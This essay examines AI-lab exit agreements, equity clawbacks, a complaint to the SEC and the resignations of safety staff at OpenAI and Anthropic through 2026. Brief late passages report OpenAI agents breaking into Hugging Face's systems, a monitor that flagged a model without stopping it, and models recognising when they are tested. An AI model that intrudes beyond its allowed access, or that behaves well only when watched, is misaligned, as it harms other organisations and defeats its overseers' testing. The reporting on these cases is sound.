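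The memo also left open how OpenAI would run its tender offers. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described three rounds since 2021, in which former employees usually sold months after current staff. In at least two rounds, former employees could sell up to $2 million of units, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. If OpenAI held one sale a year, a former employee would have needed five years to sell the $10 million that a current employee could sell in one round.

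People who had joined competitors had to sell through separate private deals. OpenAI said it had to give everyone in a tender offer the same information, which had included unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. That is a reasonable concern, but the arrangement particularly disadvantaged safety researchers, whose most obvious next employer is often another AI lab.

Departing employees also worried about the forced buyout. Each time OpenAI granted them units, they had filed a tax document valuing the grant at $0, and some asked the company whether it could now buy the units back for nothing. The fear was probably exaggerated, because a new claim on future profits can be worth nothing for tax purposes when granted and become valuable later, and the clause required a fair price at the time of the buyout. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0. Still, trust was low,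 and an employee who resigned in June wrote on the company's internal chat that their trust in its leaders was "completely broken".

OpenAI backed down on most of this later that month. CNBC reported that current and former staff would have the same sales limit, that people at competitors could join the ordinary tender offers, and that the company would no longer enforce any term forcing people to sell. Current staff would still come first if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. This puts former staff at a disadvantage whether or not they criticize the company, so it gives them no reason to stay silent.

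The first large sale under the new rules was the SoftBank offer in late 2024. Fortune noted that the offer might allow three Anthropic founders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, to sell any OpenAI shares they still held.

### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's contracts were also the subject of a formal complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets and forbids companies to impede reports to it. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to act on the complaint they had already filed, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

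The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the company made staff give up the awards Congress had created for whistleblowers. They also objected to the secrecy of the agreements. The 2024 exit release permitted reports to agencies, so the first two allegations do not fit it well. But the complaint also covered other contracts, including some that staff signed to get their jobs.

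The allegation about awards fits the release better. Anyone who signed it gave up "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. But a later paragraph limited the waiver to money "from OpenAI". SEC awards come from a public fund, so a lawyer might conclude that signers could still collect them, though an ordinary reader might not.

Senator Charles Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements, a record of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigation of OpenAI, all by 15 August. Neither a reply from OpenAI nor any SEC penalty over the complaint appears to be public. The absence of a public penalty does not show that the SEC rejected the complaint, because the agency often investigates in private and does not usually announce when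 it closes a case.

An SEC fine for OpenAI's agreements might not have been large. In May 2026 the SEC fined the retailer Foot Locker for separation agreements that let former staff take part in investigations but made them give up any award. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that 148 people had signed and that the fine was $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement. At that rate, 500 OpenAI agreements would cost the company $500,000, less than many departing employees each stood to lose. The SEC has sometimes imposed much larger fines, including $18 million on J.P. Morgan in January 2024 for agreements that discouraged clients from reporting to the agency.

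### Anthropic's severance terms

OpenAI's reversal led people to ask about its competitors. In the summer of 2024, a critic alleged on the LessWrong forum that Anthropic had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and never to reveal that the agreements existed.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had come to think this routine use conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against someone raising safety concerns.

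McCandlish also regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. The critic objected that the ones he had seen were not unclear. A former signatory agreed, writing under McCandlish's comment that their agreement had been "very explicit" in forbidding them to discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic had since released them from it. In a second reply, McCandlish said Anthropic was claiming only that anyone who had signed a confidential agreement was now free to say so, not that it had never offered such agreements. Like OpenAI, Anthropic would continue to honour mutual agreements.

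The critics were right about the secrecy, and Anthropic's first answer understated it. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence against McCandlish's account of the money, and the financial terms were very different from OpenAI's. An Anthropic leaver who refused to sign lost severance pay, probably a few weeks' or months' salary, but kept her shares. Outsiders could still misread the silence of someone who signed at Anthropic as easily as that of someone who signed at OpenAI, because they did not know that either agreement existed.

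Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages the risks of its models. In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment that any non-disparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose the clause. This is a clearer assurance than a forum comment, but Anthropic can revise the policy, so the same words in a departing employee's own contract would protect her better.

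No exit agreement from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears to be public, and no full agreement from Google DeepMind does either. The lifelong restrictions at DeepMind that researchers objected to in late 2026 are known mainly through press reports. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether either company makes departing staff's equity depend on their silence.

### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

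Barnes and Hilton doubted that OpenAI would ever enforce its agreement against a reasonable critic, because doing so would damage the company. Meta did seek to enforce its agreement with a critic, Sarah Wynn-Williams. She worked on public policy at the company, then called Facebook, until 2017, and accepted a non-disparagement promise in her severance agreement. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir accusing the company's leaders of serious misconduct.

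Meta called the book false and defamatory and went to arbitration. Within days, an emergency arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company while the case continued. The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller.

Wynn-Williams testified in April 2025 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Hawley said at the hearing that Meta was threatening her with $50,000 in damages every time she mentioned the company in public, even if what she said was true. That September, the Guardian described the figure more narrowly, as damages for each material breach of her severance agreement, and reported that she had not yet had to pay anything. Hawley opened an inquiry in July 2026.

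Her case shows that a company may enforce a promise of silence more than seven years after an employee made it, even without taking back any shares, although her book is not a warning about AI safety and she had no vested equity at risk under the agreement. At $50,000 a breach, ten interviews would cost $500,000, the most Ingrid was willing to give up to warn the public. Enforcement also drew attention to the book, as Barnes and Hilton might have predicted. The risk of such attention may deter a company from suing, but it does little to help a former employee who has to pay for her own defence.

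## Who spoke before and after OpenAI dropped the clause, 2019 to 2025

From 2019, OpenAI had a clause that tied vested equity to an exit agreement. The company dropped the clause on 23 May 2024. More former staff criticised OpenAI after that date than before it, but several other changes in the same months could also explain the increase.

The table lists the best-known people who left OpenAI. A "first criticism" is the first public statement a person made under their own name criticizing OpenAI's conduct, including remarks about all the leading labs. General warnings about AI don't count, because the exit agreement did not forbid them.

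| Person | Left OpenAI | Equity at stake | Signed? | First public criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | 2019 | None vested | No | November 2023, on X |
| Founders of Anthropic | 2020–21 | Not public | Probably, on mutual terms | Very little before 2025 |
| Jacob Hilton | Early 2023 | Not public | Yes | May 2024, on X |
| William Saunders | February 2024 | Not public | Not confirmed | June 2024, to the New York Times |
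| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April 2024 (fired) | Close to $1 million | No | June 2024, on a podcast |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | $1.7 million to nearly $2 million | No | April 2024, on an internet forum |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Not public | Not confirmed | 17 May 2024, on X |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | About $7 billion by 2026 | Probably, on mutual terms | October 2025, under oath |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Not public | Clause already dropped | October 2024, in a newsletter |
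| Steven Adler | November 2024 | Not public | Clause already dropped | January 2025, on X |

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. He came to believe there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, according to a New York Times story that the NZ Herald reprinted. In 2023 he urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, to "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly".

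Kokotajlo then refused to sign the exit agreement. He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million and was prepared to lose all of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), put the equity at 85% of Kokotajlo's family's net worth. If both figures are right, the family had about $2 million, and Kokotajlo expected his refusal to leave them with $300,000. He probably kept the equity, but he could not have known that he would when he refused.

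Few people would give up $1.7 million for a freedom they might never use. Kokotajlo may have found the choice easier because he thought there was an even chance that AI would match human abilities by 2027. One commenter under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argued that money will hardly matter after that point, since people will either be dead or living in a utopia. Others replied that former staff might care about the years before then or want money for safety work, and that financial ruin would make it harder to do anything else.

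The replies are right that money would still matter. But the argument suggests that a financial threat works least well on the most alarmed staff. It would tend to silence moderately worried people, whom outsiders might have found more persuasive.

Because Kokotajlo refused to sign, he was also free to mention the agreement, which signers had promised to keep secret. He was still bound by the NDA he signed when he joined.

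Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, also refused to sign. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. In June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had turned down nearly $1 million in equity by not signing, though it is unclear whether he had already earned it. He also said he had sent board members a memo about weak security and received a formal warning for it. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his firing.

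### Leavers who said little at first

The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI more than three years before outsiders learned of the clause, and for years they said little in public against their old employer. Dario Amodei usually explained the split by describing his group's belief in safety research, although in 2025 he added that such work cannot succeed under leaders who are insincere or dishonest. The clause may have had little to do with the founders' restraint. They probably had mutual agreements with OpenAI. They were also building a competing company, and attacks on OpenAI might have looked like salesmanship.

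Some of the sharpest criticism by a former OpenAI researcher before May 2024 came from Geoffrey Irving, who had no money at stake. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back within days, Irving wrote on X that Altman had lied to him on various occasions. He later explained in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that he had left before his vesting cliff, so he never held vested OpenAI equity, and that he had never been under a non-disparagement agreement.

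The financial argument predicts this, though one case is weak evidence. Jacob Coxon, who criticised Anthropic in 2026, was in a similar position, having left before any of his equity there vested, according to what he told Mills.

William Saunders fits the argument better than anyone else in the table. He was a research engineer who worked on controlling future AI systems. He resigned on 15 February 2024 and announced it on the LessWrong forum without giving a reason. Asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment", according to Mowshowitz. In June, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from the clause, he told the New York Times that he had not signed up for a company that released things first and fixed them afterwards. He does not appear to have said whether the clause explains his earlier answer.

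Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left in early 2023, wrote on X on 24 May 2024, the day after OpenAI released him, that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. He added that he had not intended to criticise OpenAI at the time, so the threat led him to sign but did not suppress a warning. He also wrote that many former employees would still be scared to speak while OpenAI controlled their chances to sell equity.

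### Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever

Leike and Sutskever led the same safety team and resigned in the same week, but only Leike criticised the company. On 17 May 2024, the day after he left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that he was concerned OpenAI was not on course to be ready for its next generations of models.

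Leike wrote his posts six days before OpenAI decided to release former staff, so that decision cannot explain them. If he had the usual week to sign, he may still have been deciding whether to. He may therefore have risked his equity by posting, but he has not said how much he held or what he signed.

Sutskever's farewell message said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Eight months later, Nolan (2025) noted in Fortune that Sutskever still had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Yet he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had spent a year gathering proof of alleged dishonesty by Altman, the company's chief executive (*Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, The Star, 2026).

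He told the same court that his stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $7 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026). A public warning with a one in ten chance of cutting OpenAI's value by 15% would cost him $105 million on average. But he probably had a mutual agreement too, and he was starting his own AI company. He had also already acted on his concerns by voting to fire Altman. Any of these could account for his silence.

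Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified at the same trial that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony and Sutskever's support the first premise of the financial argument, that some departing staff have serious concerns they do not share with the public. However, both mainly discussed Altman's honesty rather than a particular danger, and they spoke at length only when questioned in court.

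### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

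The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
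2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those three bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

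The first request went further than OpenAI's promise not to cancel anyone's units, because excluding a critic from a tender offer would also hinder a vested benefit. OpenAI did not change its tender offer rules until later in June.

The fourth request was the boldest because it would limit the NDAs that protect a company's secrets. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go public.

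OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She said employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline, but did not say whether OpenAI would accept the four requests. Google does not appear to have published a reply. Anthropic's October 2024 commitment on non-disparagement clauses met part of the first request.

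The letter also had some influence on lawmakers. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the dispute over OpenAI's exit papers helped convince employees, commentators and legislators that AI whistleblowers needed new legal protection.

Two former OpenAI employees stayed anonymous even though OpenAI had promised twelve days earlier not to cancel vested units. They may have distrusted the promise, worried about future share sales, or feared for their careers. The four current employees had more to lose, including their jobs and unvested equity, and Kokotajlo said they had signed anonymously because they feared retaliation.

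### Few new facts

On the day the letter was published, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for offering few details. It found only one specific allegation in Kokotajlo's interview with the New York Times. He said he had been told that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI.

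Microsoft initially denied the allegation, but the Times later reported that the company had acknowledged using an early version of GPT-4 in some of the tests. Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI safety researcher, described the same episode in court in May 2026, according to NeuronFeed. The allegation was therefore specific and largely correct, and a safety researcher who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement would have taken a risk by making it.

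Saunders said more in September 2024, when he testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He said weaknesses in OpenAI's security would, for long periods, have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. OpenAI's exit release exempted reports to government agencies, but it is unclear whether this would have covered testimony at a public hearing in Congress.

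He and Kokotajlo also wrote to Scott Wiener, the sponsor of a Californian AI safety bill, that OpenAI's objections to the bill did "not seem in good faith". This criticism was based on the company's public position and required no confidential information, but the exit agreement would still have forbidden it.

In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists Adler, Campbell, Hilton, Kokotajlo and Saunders among them. The group argued that OpenAI was abandoning its non-profit mission. The judge refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before her.

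Todor Markov, who had accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements, still held OpenAI shares. He told Goldman that they made up a large fraction of his life's savings and that he stood to lose a lot of money if the lawsuit succeeded. Hilton also disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI when he criticised its contracts. So owning shares does not always keep former employees quiet, though anyone it did keep quiet would not have signed the brief.

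Brundage and Adler left after OpenAI had dropped the clause, and both started with general remarks. Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for highly capable AI, wrote in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. In January 2025 Adler called the race between labs a very risky gamble. Both criticised OpenAI more directly later in 2025. In March Brundage accused it of rewriting the history of how cautiously it had released an early model. In October Adler wrote in the New York Times that the public should not simply trust the company's assurances about users' mental health. Loyalty to former colleagues might explain their early caution, but the clause cannot.

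### Did the clause keep anyone quiet?

Mowshowitz listed seven safety researchers who had left OpenAI in the six months before his post: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Saunders, Kokotajlo, Pavel Izmailov and Ryan Lowe. On 16 May 2024, the day before Leike's thread and Piper's first report, apparently only Kokotajlo had criticised the company in public. By the end of April 2025, five of the seven had done so. Lowe was the last of the five. He signed an open letter, reported by Fortune, against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company.

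The number of critics rose from one to five, but OpenAI's decision to release former staff from the clause could explain at most two of the four new critics, Saunders and Lowe. Leike spoke before OpenAI released anyone, and Aschenbrenner had never agreed to the clause. Lowe did not sign the letter until eleven months after the release.

The rate of public criticism is lower in a larger group of leavers. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI and that only about 16 remained, which means about 14 had left. The article names ten people who left, including Leike and Sutskever. By April 2025, at least three of the ten (Leike, Markov and Jeffrey Wu) had publicly criticised OpenAI. Kokotajlo's figures are one critic's estimate, and he said he could not speak to everyone's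 reasons for leaving.

Criticism was even rarer among former staff as a whole. The Right to Warn letter, the court brief and the letter that Lowe signed carry the names of 17 former OpenAI employees. Leike, Aschenbrenner and Brundage bring the total to 20. Not all 20 were among the 500 or more people who might have signed exit agreements, but even if they had been, they would make up at most 4% of that group. However, most former staff did not work on safety, and many may have had nothing to report.

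None of the people in the table appears to have said that they withheld a safety warning to protect their equity. Hilton signed for the money but had no criticism planned. Beth Barnes, who also signed, did not recall the threat affecting her decisions. Vox reported in May 2024 that few employees would talk publicly about their loss of trust in Altman, partly because of the exit agreements. This deserves some weight because the Vox reporter had spoken to people inside the company, but she did not name anyone the agreements had silenced.

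The lack of such accounts is only moderate evidence against the claim. Someone who held back a warning to protect her shares would have to admit putting money before public safety, and few people would volunteer that. The people most affected may also have the largest stakes, and so the strongest reason to stay silent.

Confidentiality obligations probably held back more information than the clause did, and they still bound former employees after OpenAI released them from the clause. That would explain why so many of them gave strong opinions with so few details, and it matches the letter's complaint about "broad confidentiality agreements". The clause probably had more effect on who was willing to give those opinions under their own names.

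### What else changed in 2024

Press attention rose sharply the same week OpenAI gave up the clause. The New York Times story gave another reason for the June letter: the resignations of Leike and Sutskever had spurred other former employees to speak out. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, also gave the group free legal help. In the earlier model's terms, Lessig reduced the legal cost of speaking at about the same time as OpenAI reduced the financial cost.

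Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories came from OpenAI. If general interest in AI safety had been enough to make people speak out, more should have come forward from Google DeepMind and Anthropic too. This is only weak evidence that dropping the clause led people to speak out, because the press was also paying far more attention to OpenAI than to its competitors.

The board crisis of November 2023 had given people more to criticise. Kokotajlo told Goldman that his concerns began earlier, but that the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". Several safety staff resigned over the next six months, and people who leave in anger tend to speak soon afterwards. Criticism would therefore probably have increased somewhat by mid-2024 even if OpenAI had kept the clause.

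Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats, had no OpenAI shares to lose, yet they too waited until late May 2024 to set out their case against Altman at length, in an article for The Economist. Toner said they had written most of it before the dispute over the exit agreements. Something other than the clause must have delayed them, perhaps the investigation of the crisis that a law firm conducted for OpenAI and finished in March.

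OpenAI was also growing quickly, from a few hundred employees in 2022 to several thousand in 2025. If 15% of staff leave each year and 3% of those who leave criticise the company publicly, a lab with 150 employees would produce a new critic about every 18 months, while a lab with 2,000 would produce nine a year. The number of critics could therefore rise more than tenfold without former employees becoming any more willing to speak.

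The hardest problem is that nobody has a full record of who left, what each person owned and what each would have said. A confidential survey of the roughly 500 people who might have signed could begin to fill the gap, but nobody appears to have done one.

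## Safety resignations in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI had promised not to cancel former employees' vested units, and Anthropic maintained that it had never made vested equity depend on silence. Several people left the two companies that year over safety or ethics and publicly explained why. Because no clawback was known to be in force, their departures make it easier to see the other financial pressures: the unvested equity people lose by resigning, the limits on when they can sell, and the shares they keep.

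| Person | Left | Main concern | Equity at stake | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February | How hard it is to act on one's values | Not public | Letter to colleagues, posted on X |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February | Advertising in ChatGPT | Not public | Essay in the New York Times |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI, March | Contract with the Pentagon | Not public | Social media |
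| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September | A race to build self-improving AI | Gave up all his Anthropic equity, kept OpenAI equity | Posts on X, then an interview |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, by October | A culture of trial and error | Not public | Essay in The Atlantic, then a radio interview |

Coxon appears to be the only one of the five who has discussed his equity in public.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that some of the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

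Mills reported that the posts had more than 115 million views by the next day. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, put the figure at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times the count for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. One person can account for several views, but no earlier resignation from an AI lab seems to have reached an audience this large.

Some headlines gave the wrong impression of Coxon's experience. Fortune's headline for *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) referred to what he saw in three years "at the lab". The article makes clear that the three years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he spent roughly two years and eight months of that time at OpenAI.

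He told Mills that Anthropic's staff must serve six months before any stock vests. He left two months before that point and lost the whole grant. He does not appear to have said what it was worth. Staying two more months would have brought him half a year's stock, worth about $120,000 to $160,000 if he was paid like the median engineer in AIWI's sample. A pretraining researcher may well have had a much larger grant. The timing was also expensive, because he would have reached six months in early November, shortly before Anthropic set the price for its stock-market listing.

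He would have lost this unvested equity by leaving even if he had said nothing. After he resigned, Anthropic held no equity of his that it could threaten to cancel or stop him from selling. His case therefore shows that he was willing to give up unvested equity to leave, but we can infer little from it about whether he would have risked vested equity to speak out.

His OpenAI shares are a better test of that. Coxon told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", answering sceptics who think warnings about powerful AI are a form of advertising. He accused both companies, although his OpenAI shares might gain from trouble at Anthropic alone. Senator Bernie Sanders, who endorsed his concerns, said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development, and a pause would probably make OpenAI shares worth less. Coxon also criticised OpenAI while still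 relying on it to run the sales at which he could most easily turn his shares into cash. It is hard to say how much courage this took without knowing how much he holds.

### What Coxon did not allege

Coxon worried that companies under pressure to race might "skip steps in the oversight process" in the future. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule or hiding a test result, and he told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive, and that it helped people justify pushing ahead.

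His most concrete point was that models often recognise when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This matters because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass them and still be dangerous. But AI developers had already published research on models' ability to recognise tests.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan for the industry to develop AI more cautiously. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at least one senior researcher still at the company, Evan Hubinger, also said publicly that Coxon was correct. In paddo's view, the disagreement "was never about the facts". That seems right, because Coxon and Amodei both thought the technology could be catastrophic but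 differed over whether a responsible company should keep building it.

Amodei's agreement also made this kind of warning less risky. A former employee who repeats what the chief executive has said in public is unlikely to be sued for it or to lose many friends at the company, whereas Kokotajlo had no such reassurance in April 2024.

### David Robinson

Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its models, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. On 3 October The Atlantic published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". OpenAI releases systems and strengthens their safeguards when problems emerge, a practice it calls iterative deployment. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for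 trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson argued that this had become too dangerous because it guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the systems become more capable.

David Robinson wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A week later he told NPR that the culture at OpenAI was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

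OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when needed. It had some evidence for this, since, as Constantin noted, it had shelved a launch that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But one shelved launch doesn't settle Robinson's complaint, which was about the company's habits over several years.

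The amount of money he had at stake is not public, but it was probably substantial, because he joined before most of the rise in OpenAI's valuation. On a four-year vesting schedule, about seven-eighths of his first grant would have vested by the time he left. OpenAI's August buyback came weeks before his essay. If he sold then, his case would fit the prediction that people wait to speak until they have sold. If he still holds most of his shares, he used a national magazine to criticise a company that controls his next chance to sell.

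Robinson's timing has other explanations. Less than four weeks earlier, Coxon's posts had shown that a resignation could get results. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, recounted that by the end of September AI executives had met President Trump and signed a non-binding pledge to adopt more safety measures. This gave people who had thought speaking out was useless some reason to reconsider. Robinson also seems to have decided late. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a dramatic Chinese retelling of his essay, he was still advertising on X on 10 September for an editor to work on safety transparency.

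### The resignations of February and March

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. On 9 February he posted on X the letter he had sent to colleagues. In it he warned that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and several other crises. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* called the letter cryptic and noted that he gave no specific reason for leaving. He came closest to criticism when he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

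The letter doesn't show whether he held something back for financial reasons. A non-disparagement agreement is an unlikely explanation, given Anthropic's 2024 commitment on such clauses. He may have been protecting confidential information or former colleagues, or he may have had no particular incident in mind.

Hitzig's criticism was much more specific. Two days after Sharma's post, she resigned from OpenAI in a New York Times essay that attacked the company's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, a business choice that was visible to the public. She had spent two years at OpenAI and helped shape pricing and early safety policies, according to *The Safety Exodus*, an online article about the departures.

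Kalinowski, who had led hardware work on OpenAI's robotics team since November 2024, resigned over the company's contract with the Pentagon, citing surveillance and autonomous weapons (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*). OpenAI had already announced the partnership. She wrote on social media that she was resigning on "principle" (Michigan Public, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*).

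The five people in the table are a small and unusual group. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, also left in 2026, and The Next Web described him as the latest of several senior safety figures to leave or lose their posts in a reorganisation. Many less senior people must have left OpenAI and Anthropic without press coverage. If 5% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees left during the year, that would be 265 people, including Sharma and Coxon, and nobody outside the company would know whether the other 263 had safety concerns.

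### Had earlier critics waited to vest?

Mills contrasted Coxon with earlier researchers, particularly at Google, who had resigned over safety "after years of work, and presumably after their stock vested". Axios had reported on departures from Google DeepMind in June. Mills was assuming that the stock had vested, and gave no figures for what any of the researchers owned.

People who have worked somewhere for years have normally vested something, so the presumption is reasonable. But it does not show that they delayed leaving or speaking for the money. Suppose a company loses 15% of its staff each year and people are equally likely to leave at any point in their service. If the company isn't growing, only about 8% of leavers will go within their first six months. If it doubles in size every year, the share is about 35%, because new hires make up much more of the staff. Coxon, who left within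 six months, is one of the five people in the table, and the other four had probably all passed a six-month cliff. That share of 20% falls between the two figures, and five people are too few to show anything either way. New staff have also seen less that might alarm them, which could itself make early safety resignations rarer.

The contrast also makes longer-serving staff seem to have given up less than they did, because passing the cliff does not mean that a whole grant has vested. Kalinowski left after about sixteen months. If her grant vested over four years, she gave up two-thirds of it. Because she held a senior post, that may have been worth more than everything Coxon gave up.

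Some readers were harsher than Mills. When Robinson's essay appeared, online commenters proposed that anyone who publicly resigns from an AI company on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信* (2026), a Chinese technology report, quotes one commenter's summary of such essays: the writer has made enough money in AI and can now speak freely about it.

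The sneer contains a serious claim that wealth makes people freer to speak. Suppose that speaking would cost Ingrid $250,000 in legal, career and social costs, as before, and that she has $500,000 in savings. If she had left before her vesting cliff, speaking would cost her half of what she owned. If she had vested and sold $2 million of shares, it would cost her a tenth of her $2.5 million. Vested equity can therefore keep people quiet while the company can still cancel it or block its sale, but protect them once they have sold it.

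This does not make a rich critic's warning less likely to be true. The proposed disclosure would still be useful, because nobody can test how money affects who speaks without knowing what each person owned. Coxon volunteered some of this information, which strengthened his case with sceptics.

### Judgements rather than hidden facts

Judging by press accounts, none of the five revealed anything important that their employer had been concealing. Hitzig and Kalinowski objected to decisions their employers had already announced, Sharma gave no details, and Coxon offered an insider's assessment of where the AI race was heading.

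Robinson came closest to disclosing new information. He discussed a summer incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also wrote about a later failure. According to 新智元, a monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and someone shut down the training run by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI had already disclosed the Hugging Face breach and other cases of agents misbehaving, but Robinson connected them to how the company worked. He added that he had never met a colleague there with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. An outsider could not easily have known this, though it is not a trade secret.

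Robinson had supervised a dozen safety reports, so his opinion that OpenAI was not careful enough should count for more than an outsider's. But readers cannot check his opinion as they could check a leaked test result, and OpenAI could answer it with a general assurance.

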